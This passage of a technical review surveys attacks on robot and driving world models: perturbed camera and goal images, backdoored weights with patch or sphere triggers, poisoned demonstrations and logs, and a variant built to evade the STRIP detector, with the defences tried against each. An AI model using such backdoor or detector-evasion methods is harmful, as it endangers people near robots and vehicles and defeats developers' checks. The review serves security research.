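where $x$ is the starting image, $\delta$ the change to it, $\eta$ the budget, $\tau$ the sequence of controls and $v_\theta$ the predicted velocity. The program searches for controls under which the current change works badly and then improves the change against them. It concentrates on the earliest steps of generation, which settle the overall structure of the scene. When the researchers spread the attack evenly over all steps instead, it had little effect.

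The damage spreads because the models generate video in short pieces and use earlier pieces as input for later ones. Shen and colleagues altered 100 images for each model and generated three videos from each image with different controls. They limited the alterations to 0.05, or about 13 colour steps. The table shows results for the attack that only minimises the velocity and does not search for difficult controls.

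| Model and measure | Unaltered image | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, image quality (higher is better) | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.513 |
| Astra, geometric inconsistency (lower is better) | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.264 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, image quality | 0.648 | 0.647 | 0.442 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, geometric inconsistency | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.204 |

Searching for difficult controls added little to the attack. On Astra, it raised the inconsistency score only from 0.264 to 0.265, and the improvement was small even on the ten most resistant images. The simple attack already worked under different controls, presumably because every video starts from the same corrupted image.

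No robot used these videos to make a decision. The damage was also easy to see, because the frames turned grey and noisy and objects lost their shape. Someone checking such a video would probably stop the robot, so a needless interruption is more likely than an unnoticed dangerous action. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) measured how much such interruptions reduce a robot's success. Attacks on a safety gate that stops the robot if a prediction looks wrong lowered the effective success rate by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on how many false alarms the gate allowed.

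An attacker who wants to get a dangerous action past a check needs a prediction that is wrong but plausible, which seems harder to produce than one that is merely distorted. On LingBot-VA, Chen and colleagues could easily smear and distort the predicted video, but they could not steer it to a different scene. Their best attempts closed about a fifth of the distance to the target in the model's latent space, and the decoded video still showed the original scene. None of the eight attempts fooled a program that checked which scene the video showed.

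### False but plausible traffic

Driving models give attackers another route, because many of them receive more than camera images. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, attacked DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, which generate driving videos from a detailed road map and from three-dimensional boxes that mark the positions of other road users. They tried to change the meaning of the video without visibly lowering its quality. In one example, a green traffic light turned red, and in another, an oncoming bus became a truck.

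The attack first adds small changes that keep the video close to the normal one. Once the measured difference between the two falls below a threshold, a second stage pushes the video towards an image chosen by the attacker, averaging the push over several steps to avoid sudden jumps between frames. Neither stage alone succeeded in more than 11% of cases on DriveDreamer2.

The attacker needs the model's weights and gradients. Guo and colleagues describe the attack as a change to the map and box inputs, but their formulas also add the attacker's gradients to the steps that generate the video. The formulas as written therefore require control over the running model, which is much more than the ability to edit a map file.

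Twenty volunteers with driving experience rated the videos for recognisable traffic elements, physical coherence and sensible reactions to danger. An attack counted as successful if the average degradation exceeded half the scale. The targeted attack succeeded in 55% of cases on DriveDreamer2 and 41% on DriveDreamer. When GPT-5 rated the videos by the same criteria, the success rates were only 30% and 19%. Image quality changed little. On DriveDreamer2, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real videos rose from 74.9 to 75.7.

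The study gives no ratings for videos generated without an attack. These models also make mistakes when no one attacks them, so it is unclear how much of the 55% is due to the attacker. The gap between the volunteers and GPT-5 suggests that an automatic check may miss changes that people notice, but the volunteers may also have been stricter. More generally, automatic detectors catch some corrupted predictions and miss others.

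Guo and colleagues also tested the effect on driving plans. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.15% to 0.19%. These differences are small, and they come from an open-loop test, which compares plans with a recorded drive without carrying them out. The test therefore doesn't show whether a car acting on its plans would have corrected the error or made it worse.

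### Changing the action and leaving the prediction alone

An attacker may not need to falsify the prediction if the action can go wrong without it. Li and colleagues looked for changes to the camera image that satisfy

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; D_{\text{act}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{img}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{act}}$ measures how far the attack moves the robot's actions from the normal ones, $D_{\text{img}}$ measures how far it moves the predicted future, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker tries to preserve the prediction. The attack is black-box. At each decision, the attacker tries 16 altered images and uses the outputs to estimate which changes do the most harm. The budget was about 8 colour steps.

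The researchers tested the three designs from *Fast-WAM* on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks, using 20 trials per task. The best-known result is a fall in success from 96.5% to 43.1%, but it comes from the version that predicts no future at run time. It shows that the actions are vulnerable, not that they can separate from a visible prediction. The two versions that do predict a future had these success rates:

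| Camera images | Joint model | Inverse-dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Random noise | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Attack on the action only | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Attack that also preserves the prediction | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| White-box attack on the action | 49.2% | 52.8% |

Random noise with the same size limit does about three quarters as much harm as the attack that preserves the prediction, so these models are fragile even without a skilled attacker. On RoboTwin, the prediction-preserving attack did less harm, reducing the success rate from 93.3% to 87.0% for the joint model and from 92.9% to 76.5% for the inverse-dynamics model.

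Li and colleagues conclude that a robot can fail while its predicted future stays close to normal, but their measurements only partly support this. In attacks of similar strength, the predicted future changed by an average of 14.01 when the attacker ignored the prediction and 13.04 when the attacker tried to preserve it, a reduction of only 7%. Without a threshold for what an inspector would notice, it is hard to say whether either change is small.

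Failed episodes tended to have larger changes in the actions than successful ones, but the changes in the predicted future overlapped substantially between the two groups. The size of the change in the prediction was therefore a poor guide to whether the robot would fail.

The researchers did not run an independent monitor on the attacked predictions, so nobody knows how many failures a check would have caught. They also worked only in simulation, where the robot can wait while the attacker computes. The search took almost half a minute with 32 trial images per decision and more than two and a half seconds with one, although the researchers had not optimised the program for speed. An attacker could save time by computing the changes on a related model. Changes computed on one design and used on another were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points less effective, but the designs share a video generator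 and training data.

A check like the one in *WAtcher* might catch some of these attacks, because it predicts the result of the actual commands. If the attack makes the arm swing towards a glass, the new prediction should show the arm near the glass. But the check also starts its prediction from the altered image, and an adaptive attack could target the check itself.

### When a corrupted prediction changes behaviour

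A corrupted prediction can harm the robot only if it influences what the robot does. Chen and colleagues used white-box attacks on the camera image to study three systems that differ in how predictions influence the robot's actions.

In RynnVLA-002, the part that chooses actions doesn't read the predicted images, though it shares most of the network with the part that generates them. Researchers computed an attack on the predictions of one copy of the model and used it on a differently trained copy. The robot still succeeded in every trial, as it did with unaltered images. An attack aimed directly at the actions reduced success to zero.

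LingBot-VA uses its predicted future to choose actions, but it also receives new camera images as it works. Attacking the prediction lowered its success rate only from 97.8% to 96.6%, with 143 to 190 episodes per condition. The policy still can't cope with every altered image. Random noise of similar size reduced success to zero, while a fixed pattern optimised to corrupt the prediction left it between 83% and 100%. The attacker's changes damaged the prediction but happened to have little effect on the actions.

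The researchers added a planner to the third system, LaDi-WM. Every five steps, the planner draws four candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each and chooses the action with the best score. With a budget of 0.01, the attack cut success from 55% with unaltered images to 5%. Under random noise of the same size, success was 70%. The difference between the attack and the noise is far too large to be chance, but the result comes from one task with 20 trials per setting.

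It is tempting to conclude that the planner failed because it trusted a false prediction. A further test by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on this. They raised the budget to 0.06 and gave the altered image to only one part of the system at a time:

| Part that receives the altered image | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Only the scoring of candidate actions | 12 of 20 |
| Only the execution of the chosen action | 0 of 20 |
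| Both | 0 of 20 |

Corrupting the planner's scores did no harm. The planner ranks only four candidate actions, all from a trained policy, so even a bad ranking may lead to an acceptable action. The harm came through the execution step, which uses the image both directly and through predictions that refine the action. Chen and colleagues could not separate these two paths, so the experiment does not show that the false prediction caused the failure.

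### Planners with nothing else to rely on

An attack on a planner that depends entirely on its latent states provides stronger evidence. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked LeWorldModel, which, like the V-JEPA 2 planner, searches for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to that of a goal picture. In the main task, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The attacker renders a scene with the block somewhere else, then alters the real goal picture until the encoder gives it nearly the same latent state as the false scene. The attacker needs the published encoder but not the predictor or the planner, and the attack takes about half a second.

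Changing the goal picture by at most 4 colour steps reduced success from 87% to 32% over 300 episodes. Random noise twice as large had almost no effect. Altering the live camera images instead was about as harmful. The attack also worked in three other simulated environments, where the harm depended on how much the task relied on the object the attacker displaced.

The altered goal picture makes the planner find a good plan for the wrong goal, while the predictor remains as accurate as before. The predicted outcome matches the goal as the encoder represents it, so the plan would pass a check that compares the two. This attack also steered the latent state to a chosen false scene, which Chen and colleagues could not do with LingBot-VA. The task may explain the difference, since moving one block in a simple drawing is a much smaller change than replacing an entire kitchen.

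The attack by Duan and colleagues on the ranking of predicted futures provides similar evidence, with DreamerV3 as an important exception. TD-MPC2 lost almost all of its score on a simulated hopping task when the optimised patch was in view, and about half with a random patch. DreamerV3 lost 70% of its score on a task with a walking humanoid and 63% in the survival game *Crafter*, even though it does not compare futures at run time. Random patches did it little or no harm. The optimised patches may have worked because DreamerV3's policy uses the same latent state as its predictions.

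A developer can't tell from the type of system alone whether inspecting its predictions will protect the robot. They have to test whether the action depends on the predicted future and whether the predicted future depends on the action. If replacing the predicted future with a wrong one leaves the action unchanged, a false prediction will do little direct harm, but a reassuring one is also weak evidence that the action is safe. If replacing the action leaves the predicted future unchanged, the check can't detect a bad action. Shan and colleagues ran related tests on their risk network. Swapping in commands from another situation lowered its accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, and swapping in another predicted future lowered it by 10.9, so the network uses both. Repeating these tests with altered camera images would show whether it still uses both under attack.

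## Can a world model be compromised before it is deployed?

The attacks described so far alter what a robot sees while it is working. An attacker with access to the training data or the released weights can act months earlier, and may then need only an ordinary-looking object in front of the camera at run time. Researchers have compromised world models at several points before deployment, in simulation and on recorded driving data.

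### Who controls what

Few developers build a large world model from scratch. NVIDIA used 4,096 high-end graphics processors to train its video model Cosmos-Predict 2.5, as Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*. Most developers will fine-tune published weights on recordings from their own robots, from open datasets or from companies that sell demonstrations by human operators. They then use the model to plan the robot's actions or to generate experience for training a policy, and may later update the model with the robot's logs.

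An attacker can enter this chain at several points, and each gives control over something different:

| Point of entry | The attacker controls | The developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | The world model's parameters | The task, the reward, all later data and tests |
| Purchased recordings | The camera frames in them | The choice of world model, the instructions, the reward |
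| Fine-tuning data | A small share of the video clips | The other clips, the recorded driving paths, the running system |
| Logs used for updates | Some of the recorded outcomes | The starting model, the recorded actions and rewards |

Data poisoning means altering training examples to change what a model learns. It can make the model worse or plant a backdoor. Liu and colleagues divide the life of a world-model backdoor into five phases. The attacker plants it, it lies dormant through training and normal tests, a trigger activates it, and it produces a false prediction or a bad action. In the fifth phase, the system stores the bad outcome as genuine experience and learns from it. None of the experiments below tested that phase.

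Liu and colleagues also warn that one poisoned video generator can produce many poisoned training examples. The generator could therefore contaminate policies whose developers never handled the original poisoned data.

None of these experiments used a compromised model to control a physical robot or car. They show that the attacks can work, but not how well the attacks would survive real cameras, changing light and a company's full testing process.

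### Weights that mislead the developer's own optimiser

A backdoored image classifier outputs the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. A world model doesn't choose actions, so an attacker can't plant a rule like this in it. The developer later adds a policy or planner to choose the actions, for a task the attacker may not know.

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes the developer's own optimiser find the action the attacker wants. Suppose the trigger is a red patch in the camera image. The poisoned encoder maps every image with the patch to one small region of latent space. In that region, the predictor falsely predicts that the attacker's action will keep the situation stable and that any other action will lead to a bad state the agent can't escape.

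The region lies among ordinary latent states, so a policy trained on the model's rollouts passes through it and learns to take the attacker's action there. The developer's data never contain the patch, but when it appears after deployment, the encoder maps the agent's observation into that region and the policy takes the attacker's action. If the agent uses a planner, the false predictions give the highest scores to plans that begin with that action. The attack is a deliberate form of model exploitation, since the attacker plants the error that the optimiser exploits.

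The researchers tested four tasks with a planner, using the same LeWorldModel system that Bhosikar and colleagues attacked through its goal pictures. They tested four more with policies trained inside DreamerV3. For these, the developer's side trained a new reward predictor, value function and policy on clean data. The measure of control is the cosine between the agent's action $a$ and the attacker's target $a^\star$,

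$$\cos(a, a^\star) = \frac{a \cdot a^\star}{\|a\|\,\|a^\star\|},$$

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Task | Clean model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Cosine with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: reaching | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 |
| Planner: two rooms | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 |
| Planner: pushing a block | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 |
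| Planner: moving a cube | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 |
| Policy: two-legged walking | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 |
| Policy: cheetah running | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Policy: four-legged walking | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 |
| Policy: two-legged running | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 |

The planner rows give success rates and the policy rows give scores. Most poisoned models worked almost normally without the trigger, but the four-legged walker lost a quarter of its score. A developer with a clean model for comparison would notice that loss, but one with only the downloaded model might attribute it to a hard task.

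The last row tests whether the attacker needs to know the task. The attacker prepared the model for a walking task, but the developer then trained a policy to run. Four of the six joints still followed the attacker's target, but the other two moved the opposite way, which explains the low cosine. The attacker lost precise control, but the trigger still stopped the policy from running properly.

A strange patch could disturb any agent, so the researchers also showed it to agents with clean world models. The trained policies lost at most 7% of their scores, and no agent moved towards the attacker's target. The patch also did little harm to planners with clean models, except on the reaching task, where it cut success from 81% to 52%. The backdoor therefore accounts for only part of the backdoored model's fall to 11% on that task.

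The effect stopped when the trigger disappeared. In a reaching test with the patch visible for 100 steps, the average cosine was 0.02 before, 0.88 during and 0.06 afterwards, and the agent then completed the task every time.

A change in the robot's colour, a blue tint over the image and added noise of up to 32 colour steps all worked as triggers in place of a patch. With noise of only 8 steps, the attack still took control, but task success without the trigger fell to 45% on average and varied widely between runs. The encoder apparently has to be able to distinguish triggered images from normal ones. All the triggers were digital or part of the simulation, and none was printed and filmed.

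### Why repair and detection fall short

A cautious developer would first test the downloaded model on clean data. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones on measures such as reconstruction and prediction error. Three of the poisoned models fell within the normal range, and the fourth was clearly outside it. An attacker can run the same tests and release only a model that passes.

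Defenders can also try to overwrite the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. Clean data contain no images with the trigger, so the training loss has little influence on how the model handles such images. On the reaching task, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of triggered steps in which the chosen action closely matched the attacker's from 95% to 39%. But the planner still succeeded in only 8% of triggered trials, compared with 81% of normal ones.

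Gentle fine-tuning did not help with trained policies. The researchers then raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and fine-tuned a clean model in the same way. The table shows scores on the walking task.

| Learning rate | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
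| 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |

Only the highest rate removed the backdoor, and it lowered the poisoned model's normal score by about a third. With less clean data, the same rate reduced every score to about 50. The clean model's score also fell sharply, which matters because a developer who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned would have to treat every downloaded model. The clean model lost more than the poisoned one at the highest rate, but that difference may be partly due to chance, since each pair of scores comes from one newly trained policy.

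Pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem unimportant or suspicious, had a similar drawback. Removing 80% of the units from the planner's model lowered the share of steps that matched the attacker's action to 23%, but it also lowered success without the trigger to 32%.

A developer can also look for triggers at run time with STRIP, a method that blends each camera image with several clean ones. The response to a normal image changes with each blend, while a strong trigger keeps producing the same response. Comparing latent states in this way perfectly separated triggered images from normal ones, for both the patch and the fainter noise. Riaño and colleagues then built a version of the backdoor to evade this test. Detection fell to chance, with an AUC of 0.49, and the trigger still took control in 96% of episodes.

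Scanning the weights before use was no more dependable. The researchers adapted a scanner that searches for a small image change that makes the model map many different images to one latent state. It worked when given the attacker's chosen latent state. Without it, poisoned models scored between 0.66 and 0.95 and clean ones between 0.28 and 0.95, so no threshold separated them.

Even perfect detection would leave the walking robot without a safe action, because it has to do something at every step and its planner's output is no longer trustworthy.

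A digital signature can prove that a file contains the weights its publisher released, which protects against someone swapping the file on a download site, but not against a dishonest publisher or an honest one who trained on poisoned data. Riaño and colleagues recommend treating shared world models as security-sensitive components. In practice, this would mean asking who trained the model and on what data, as well as whether the file is intact.

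### An effect that outlasts the trigger

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a magenta sphere in the simulated scene as the trigger. The robot sees the sphere through its normal camera, so the attacker never touches the image data. But the attack makes an extra assumption, that the developer will not change the particular policy or planner the world model was poisoned to work with. The backdoor by Riaño and colleagues survived the training of a new policy, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether theirs would.

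The sphere was visible for about 16% of each episode. The researchers measured how far each action was from the attacker's target $a^\dagger$,

$$E = \frac{\|a - a^\dagger\|_2}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an action and 0 means an exact match. They measured it while the sphere was visible and for an equally long period afterwards. The table gives averages over two Control Suite tasks.

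| Agent | Poisoned, sphere visible | Poisoned, sphere removed | Unpoisoned, sphere removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Both Dreamer agents kept taking the attacker's action after the sphere had gone. In one task, DreamerV3 did so until the episode ended. TD-MPC2 went back to normal almost at once. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Dreamer agents' memory, since TD-MPC2 plans from only a few recent images. On one task, TD-MPC2's score fell by about 18% when the sphere appeared briefly and by 99.8% when it stayed in view throughout.

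Memory makes a lasting effect possible but doesn't guarantee one. In experiments by Riaño and colleagues, DreamerV3 had the same kind of memory, yet its walking policy returned to normal when the patch disappeared. Huang and colleagues had trained their backdoor to persist. When they omitted that objective on one task, the error after the sphere was removed rose from 0.008 to 0.80, although the sphere still controlled the agent while it was visible.

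A monitor therefore cannot treat an image without a trigger as proof that the agent is back to normal. Clearing the agent's memory after a suspicious image might end the effect, but the study did not test this.

When the sphere that triggers the backdoor was absent, the poisoned agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. Defences did little on the one DreamerV3 task used to test them. Pruning 15% of the network and then retraining it on clean data reduced the performance loss caused by the sphere from 50% to 28% and removed much of the lasting effect, but the attacker still controlled the agent while the sphere was in view. Retraining the agent to rely less on features that seem linked to a trigger lowered its normal score from 654 to 438 and left the backdoor intact. Trying to reconstruct the trigger and filter it out changed almost nothing.

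A real sphere would be less dependable than the simulated one. On a drawer-opening task, moving the simulated sphere by 2 centimetres raised the error from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51. The cameras were also simulated, at 64 by 64 pixels, and each condition covered only ten episodes.

### Safe recordings that make a clean model generate bad experience

A developer could download a world model that no one has tampered with, verify it, and still end up with a compromised policy. Rathbun and colleagues consider a company that sells robot demonstrations. The demonstrations all show safe, competent behaviour, and a policy trained directly on them would be safe. But the company has slightly altered some of the camera frames, and when a developer uses those frames as starting points for generated experience, the world model produces harmful output.

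The seller can change only the frames, not the developer's instructions or reward function. The attack is white-box, so the seller needs the weights of the developer's world model.

In the main experiment, policies learned a navigation task entirely inside DINO-WM. The researchers altered 5% of the starting states and added a trigger object. From these states, the model's predictions broke down unless the policy moved down and to the right. Training therefore favoured that move whenever the trigger was in view.

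The researchers trained policies with and without the altered states, using five random seeds, and tested them in the original simulator. When the trigger was visible, the poisoned policies chose the attacker's action much more often than the normal ones and ran into the bottom right corner. When it was absent, they did the task as well as the normal policies. The researchers demonstrated the whole attack, from altered images to a policy with a backdoor, but only on one simple task.

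The second experiment used Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which generates a video from a starting image and a written instruction. The researchers designed nine kitchen and gift-packing tasks, each with one object that the robot should leave alone. They then altered the starting image so that a harmless instruction, such as one to pick up a toy train, would produce a video of the robot putting a bomb in the gift box. They made 20 videos for each task and condition and judged them by eye. Averaged over the nine objects, the dangerous action appeared in the following share of videos:

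| Camera position | Altered image, vague instruction | Altered image, specific instruction | Unaltered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from training | 41.7% | 26.1% | 1.1% |
| Same as in training | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

Moving the camera slightly helped the attacker a great deal, which is consistent with the trouble world models have with unfamiliar viewpoints. Specific instructions, such as naming the colours of the toy train, helped the developer. The developer writes the instructions, but the seller chooses the camera, the scene and the objects. Results for individual objects also differed widely from the averages. With the moved camera and a vague instruction, the attack worked every time for a gun and only 5% of the time for a bottle of oil.

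Rathbun and colleagues did not train a language-conditioned robot policy on these videos because, they say, the tools are still too fragile. The generated videos showed impossible grasps and objects appearing from nowhere, and the model that infers the robot's actions from the video failed in the new scenes. The Cosmos results therefore show that altered frames can produce dangerous-looking demonstrations, but not that a robot would learn from them.

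Knowing where a recording came from gives limited protection, because the seller is the attacker and would vouch for the data. Inspecting the recordings doesn't help much either, since they show safe behaviour. The harm first becomes visible in the generated videos, so those need checking as well. In the researchers' tests, the safety filter supplied with Cosmos and automatic checks that compare each video with its instruction were unreliable or completely ineffective. A developer could start generation only from frames recorded in-house, but would then lose much of the variety that makes purchased data useful.

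### A cyclist who vanishes from the forecast

A driving system needs to predict where other road users will go. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) trained a driving model to predict that an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, the trigger, would disappear. In the poisoned training clips, the rider is visible in the first four frames and missing from the next four, which are real footage of the road. After fine-tuning on these clips, the model predicts an empty road when the rider appears in its input.

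The researchers paired VaViM, an open-source video model, with an action module that plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of the future. They trained the action module only on genuine driving paths. They measured the share of test clips in which the rider is missing from all four predicted frames, and the share in which the planned path continues forward when the car should slow down or yield.

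| Outcome with the rider in view | Clean fine-tuning | 2.5% poisoned clips | 5% poisoned clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from the forecast | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Car keeps going | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The clean model also loses the rider in almost a fifth of cases, so the attack's effect is best measured by the increase over that rate. When the rider appeared in only some of the first four frames, both failures occurred together in 64.8% of clips at the higher level of poisoning, compared with 5.7% for the clean model.

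Standard tests on clips without the rider did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models even scored slightly better than the clean one on image quality and planned-path accuracy.

The backdoor was not perfectly specific. A rider in blue vanished from 34.2% of forecasts and a yellow bicycle from 39.9%. Shuai and colleagues don't report how often a clean model loses either, but both rates are well above the clean model's 18.8% for the yellow rider. A developer who routinely measured how often cyclists disappear from forecasts might therefore notice a problem without knowing the trigger.

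Checking the clips themselves could also reveal the poisoning. The researchers made the poisoned clips by editing a public dataset, so a comparison with the original files would expose the changes. If an attacker supplied new footage, a program that tracks road users from frame to frame could flag those that vanish in the open. But parked vans and other obstacles also hide cyclists, so someone would have to review many false alarms. The study tested neither check.

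The whole test used recorded front-camera footage, with riders added by image editing. The system never drove, even in simulation, so the figures are for unsafe plans rather than collisions. A real car might also have a laser scanner or a separate emergency braking system that detects the rider.

### Poisoned updates

The last point of entry comes after a model is in use, when the developer updates it with new logs. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes an attacker who can edit those logs, for example through a hacked logging service or as an insider. The paper's attack, SWAAP, changes the recorded result of some actions but not the starting state, the action or the reward. It has no trigger and is meant only to make the agent perform worse.

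Lambert and colleagues showed that a model can predict well on average and still control badly. SWAAP first searches for such a model, one that predicts almost as well as the original but leads the planner to poor actions. It then searches for small changes to the logs that push the next update towards that model.

The attack targeted a TD-MPC2 agent trained on a million clean transitions, which are recorded steps from a state and action to the next state. The developer then updated the agent with 5,000 more transitions, 500 of which the attacker could alter. The table shows the total reward, averaged over ten seeds, for three of the twelve tasks. In the last column, the attacker installs the harmful model directly instead of altering logged transitions.

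| Task | Clean model | Random changes to the logs | SWAAP | Harmful model installed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |

SWAAP reduced the reward by between 4% and 25% across all twelve tasks, and did more harm than random changes on ten of them. The damage is much smaller than when the attacker controls the weights, because 500 altered transitions can move the model only partway toward the weights the attacker wants. Adding more clean data to the update weakened the attack further.

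The main experiments also made the attacker's job easier by letting SWAAP alter latent states. A robot's log usually holds camera images or sensor readings, so a real attacker would have to find images or readings that the encoder turns into the desired latent states. Hu and colleagues report a preliminary test with altered raw observations, in which the attacker did not know the victim's exact model.

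One way to screen the logs is to compare each recorded result with the old model's prediction and look for unusually large differences. SWAAP keeps its changes about as large as the model's normal errors, and on two tasks the detector did barely better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. The detector did better against a more aggressive version of the attack, with an AUC of 0.86. Discarding the most surprising fifth of the transitions made the damage worse. The researchers suspect that this removed clean data and kept the poisoned transitions.

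Testing the updated model is more promising. Its prediction error during use was higher than the clean model's on all twelve tasks, about 9% higher on one and more than three times as high on another. A developer could run the old and new models side by side in a simulator and reject an update that makes predictions or performance worse. A 4% loss would be easy to miss, though, and a clean update can also make a model slightly worse at some tasks. Hu and colleagues caution that a comparison made only after deployment may come too late to prevent harm.

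Signed logs would address the cause more directly. If the robot signs each record as it is made, the developer can detect any later edit, however small. This works only if the robot signs the record before an attacker can change it, so it would protect against someone who breaks into the storage service, but not someone who controls the robot's own software.

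## Do ensembles and penalties for uncertainty prevent exploitation?

The most widely used defence against model exploitation is to train an ensemble of world models on the same task and use it to stop the planner or policy from relying on any one model's mistakes. An action that looks good only because one model is wrong will often look worse in a separately trained model. The defence therefore works well against errors that differ between models, but it offers little protection against errors that all the models share.

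### Why the members disagree

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built an influential early ensemble for a planner called PETS. Each of its five neural networks learns from its own random sample of the recorded steps, drawn with replacement, so a step can appear more than once. If a sample is as large as the original data, it includes about 63% of the original steps. Developers usually also start each network from different random weights.

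Training fits all five networks to the same recorded outcomes, so they agree closely where recordings are plentiful. Where recordings are scarce, the training loss hardly constrains the networks, and their predictions depend on their initial weights and on which recorded steps each was trained on. Suppose a robot has thousands of recordings of slow pushes against a cup and none of fast ones. The networks will make almost identical predictions for slow pushes, but for a fast push one may predict that the cup slides and another that it tips over.

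Nothing forces them to disagree about the fast push, however. If $y$ is the true outcome, the prediction of member $i$ can be written as

$$\hat y_i = y + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own error. The spread of the predictions depends only on the $e_i$, and would be the same whether $b$ was zero or enormous. Adding members makes the average more accurate by cancelling their separate errors, but $b$ remains.

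Each PETS network also predicts a spread of outcomes, but Chua and colleagues warn that this spread takes arbitrary values for unfamiliar inputs. Missing data must therefore be detected from disagreement between the networks, a point that became important in later disputes.

### Planning and training with several models

To score a plan, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, uses the networks to predict a separate future for each one, and averages the rewards of these futures. Like the V-JEPA 2 planner, it replans after every action. On a simulated half-cheetah, PETS needed 1/8 as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard algorithms that learn without a world model.

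Only part of this gain came from having an ensemble. A single network that predicted a spread of outcomes generally did better than an ensemble whose members each predicted one outcome. An ensemble whose members each predicted a spread did best on every task except the simplest.

A few months earlier, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) had used an ensemble to train a policy in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (ME-TRPO). When they used a single model on a simulated swimmer, the policy clearly exploited the model, as the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell. Performance improved step by step with 5, 10 and 20 models, most noticeably on the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. The models in an ensemble shared the same training data and differed only in their initial weights and the order of the examples.

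ME-TRPO picks a member of its ensemble at random to predict each imagined step. It stops updating the policy when fewer than 70% of the members still predict an improvement, then collects new data and retrains the models. With the average or median of the predictions instead of a random member's, the half-cheetah's performance fell late in training. An average is still one fixed model, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. With random switching, behavior that exploits one member's error tends to fail at the next step, when another member makes the prediction.

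*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) combined an ensemble with very short rollouts. Its method, MBPO, starts each rollout from a real state in the agent's recorded experience and follows the current policy for a few steps in the learned model. This leaves little time for model errors to accumulate, and many short rollouts still provide plenty of training data for the policy.

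The paper's analysis shows when this should help. Let $J$ be a policy's real value and $J_k$ its value under the scheme with $k$-step rollouts. The policy has moved by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ from the one that collected the data, and the model misplaces at most a share $\epsilon_m$ of the probability, on average, at each step taken by the new policy. With rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, the paper's bound simplifies to

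$$J \;\ge\; J_k - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Longer rollouts shrink the first term, because they include more of the new policy's behaviour, but they enlarge the second. Going from no rollout to one step improves the bound only if $\epsilon_m$ is smaller than $\epsilon_\pi$. Under a more cautious version of the bound, which uses the worst case for model error after the policy changes, it is always best not to use the model at all. Janner and colleagues measured this error instead of using the worst case, and found that a model trained on more data loses less accuracy as the policy changes.

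On the Ant task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million. On a hopping robot task, even single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit, while 200-step rollouts did worse than shorter ones and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The researchers also checked for exploitation on the hopping task and found that predicted returns correlated closely with real ones. Across the tasks they tested, the models tended to underestimate real returns.

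MBPO applies no penalty for uncertainty, but its agent keeps collecting real experience. If the policy moves towards situations that the model predicts wrongly, the next round of data can correct the model. An agent trained only on a fixed dataset gets no such correction.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

For a fixed dataset, a common approach is to lower the score of any behaviour for which the models' predictions are uncertain. Suppose five models score two plans as in the first two rows below. In the third row, all five models share an error that makes plan B look better than it is.

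| Plan | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 8, 9, 8 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| B | 14, 6, 15, 5, 12 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
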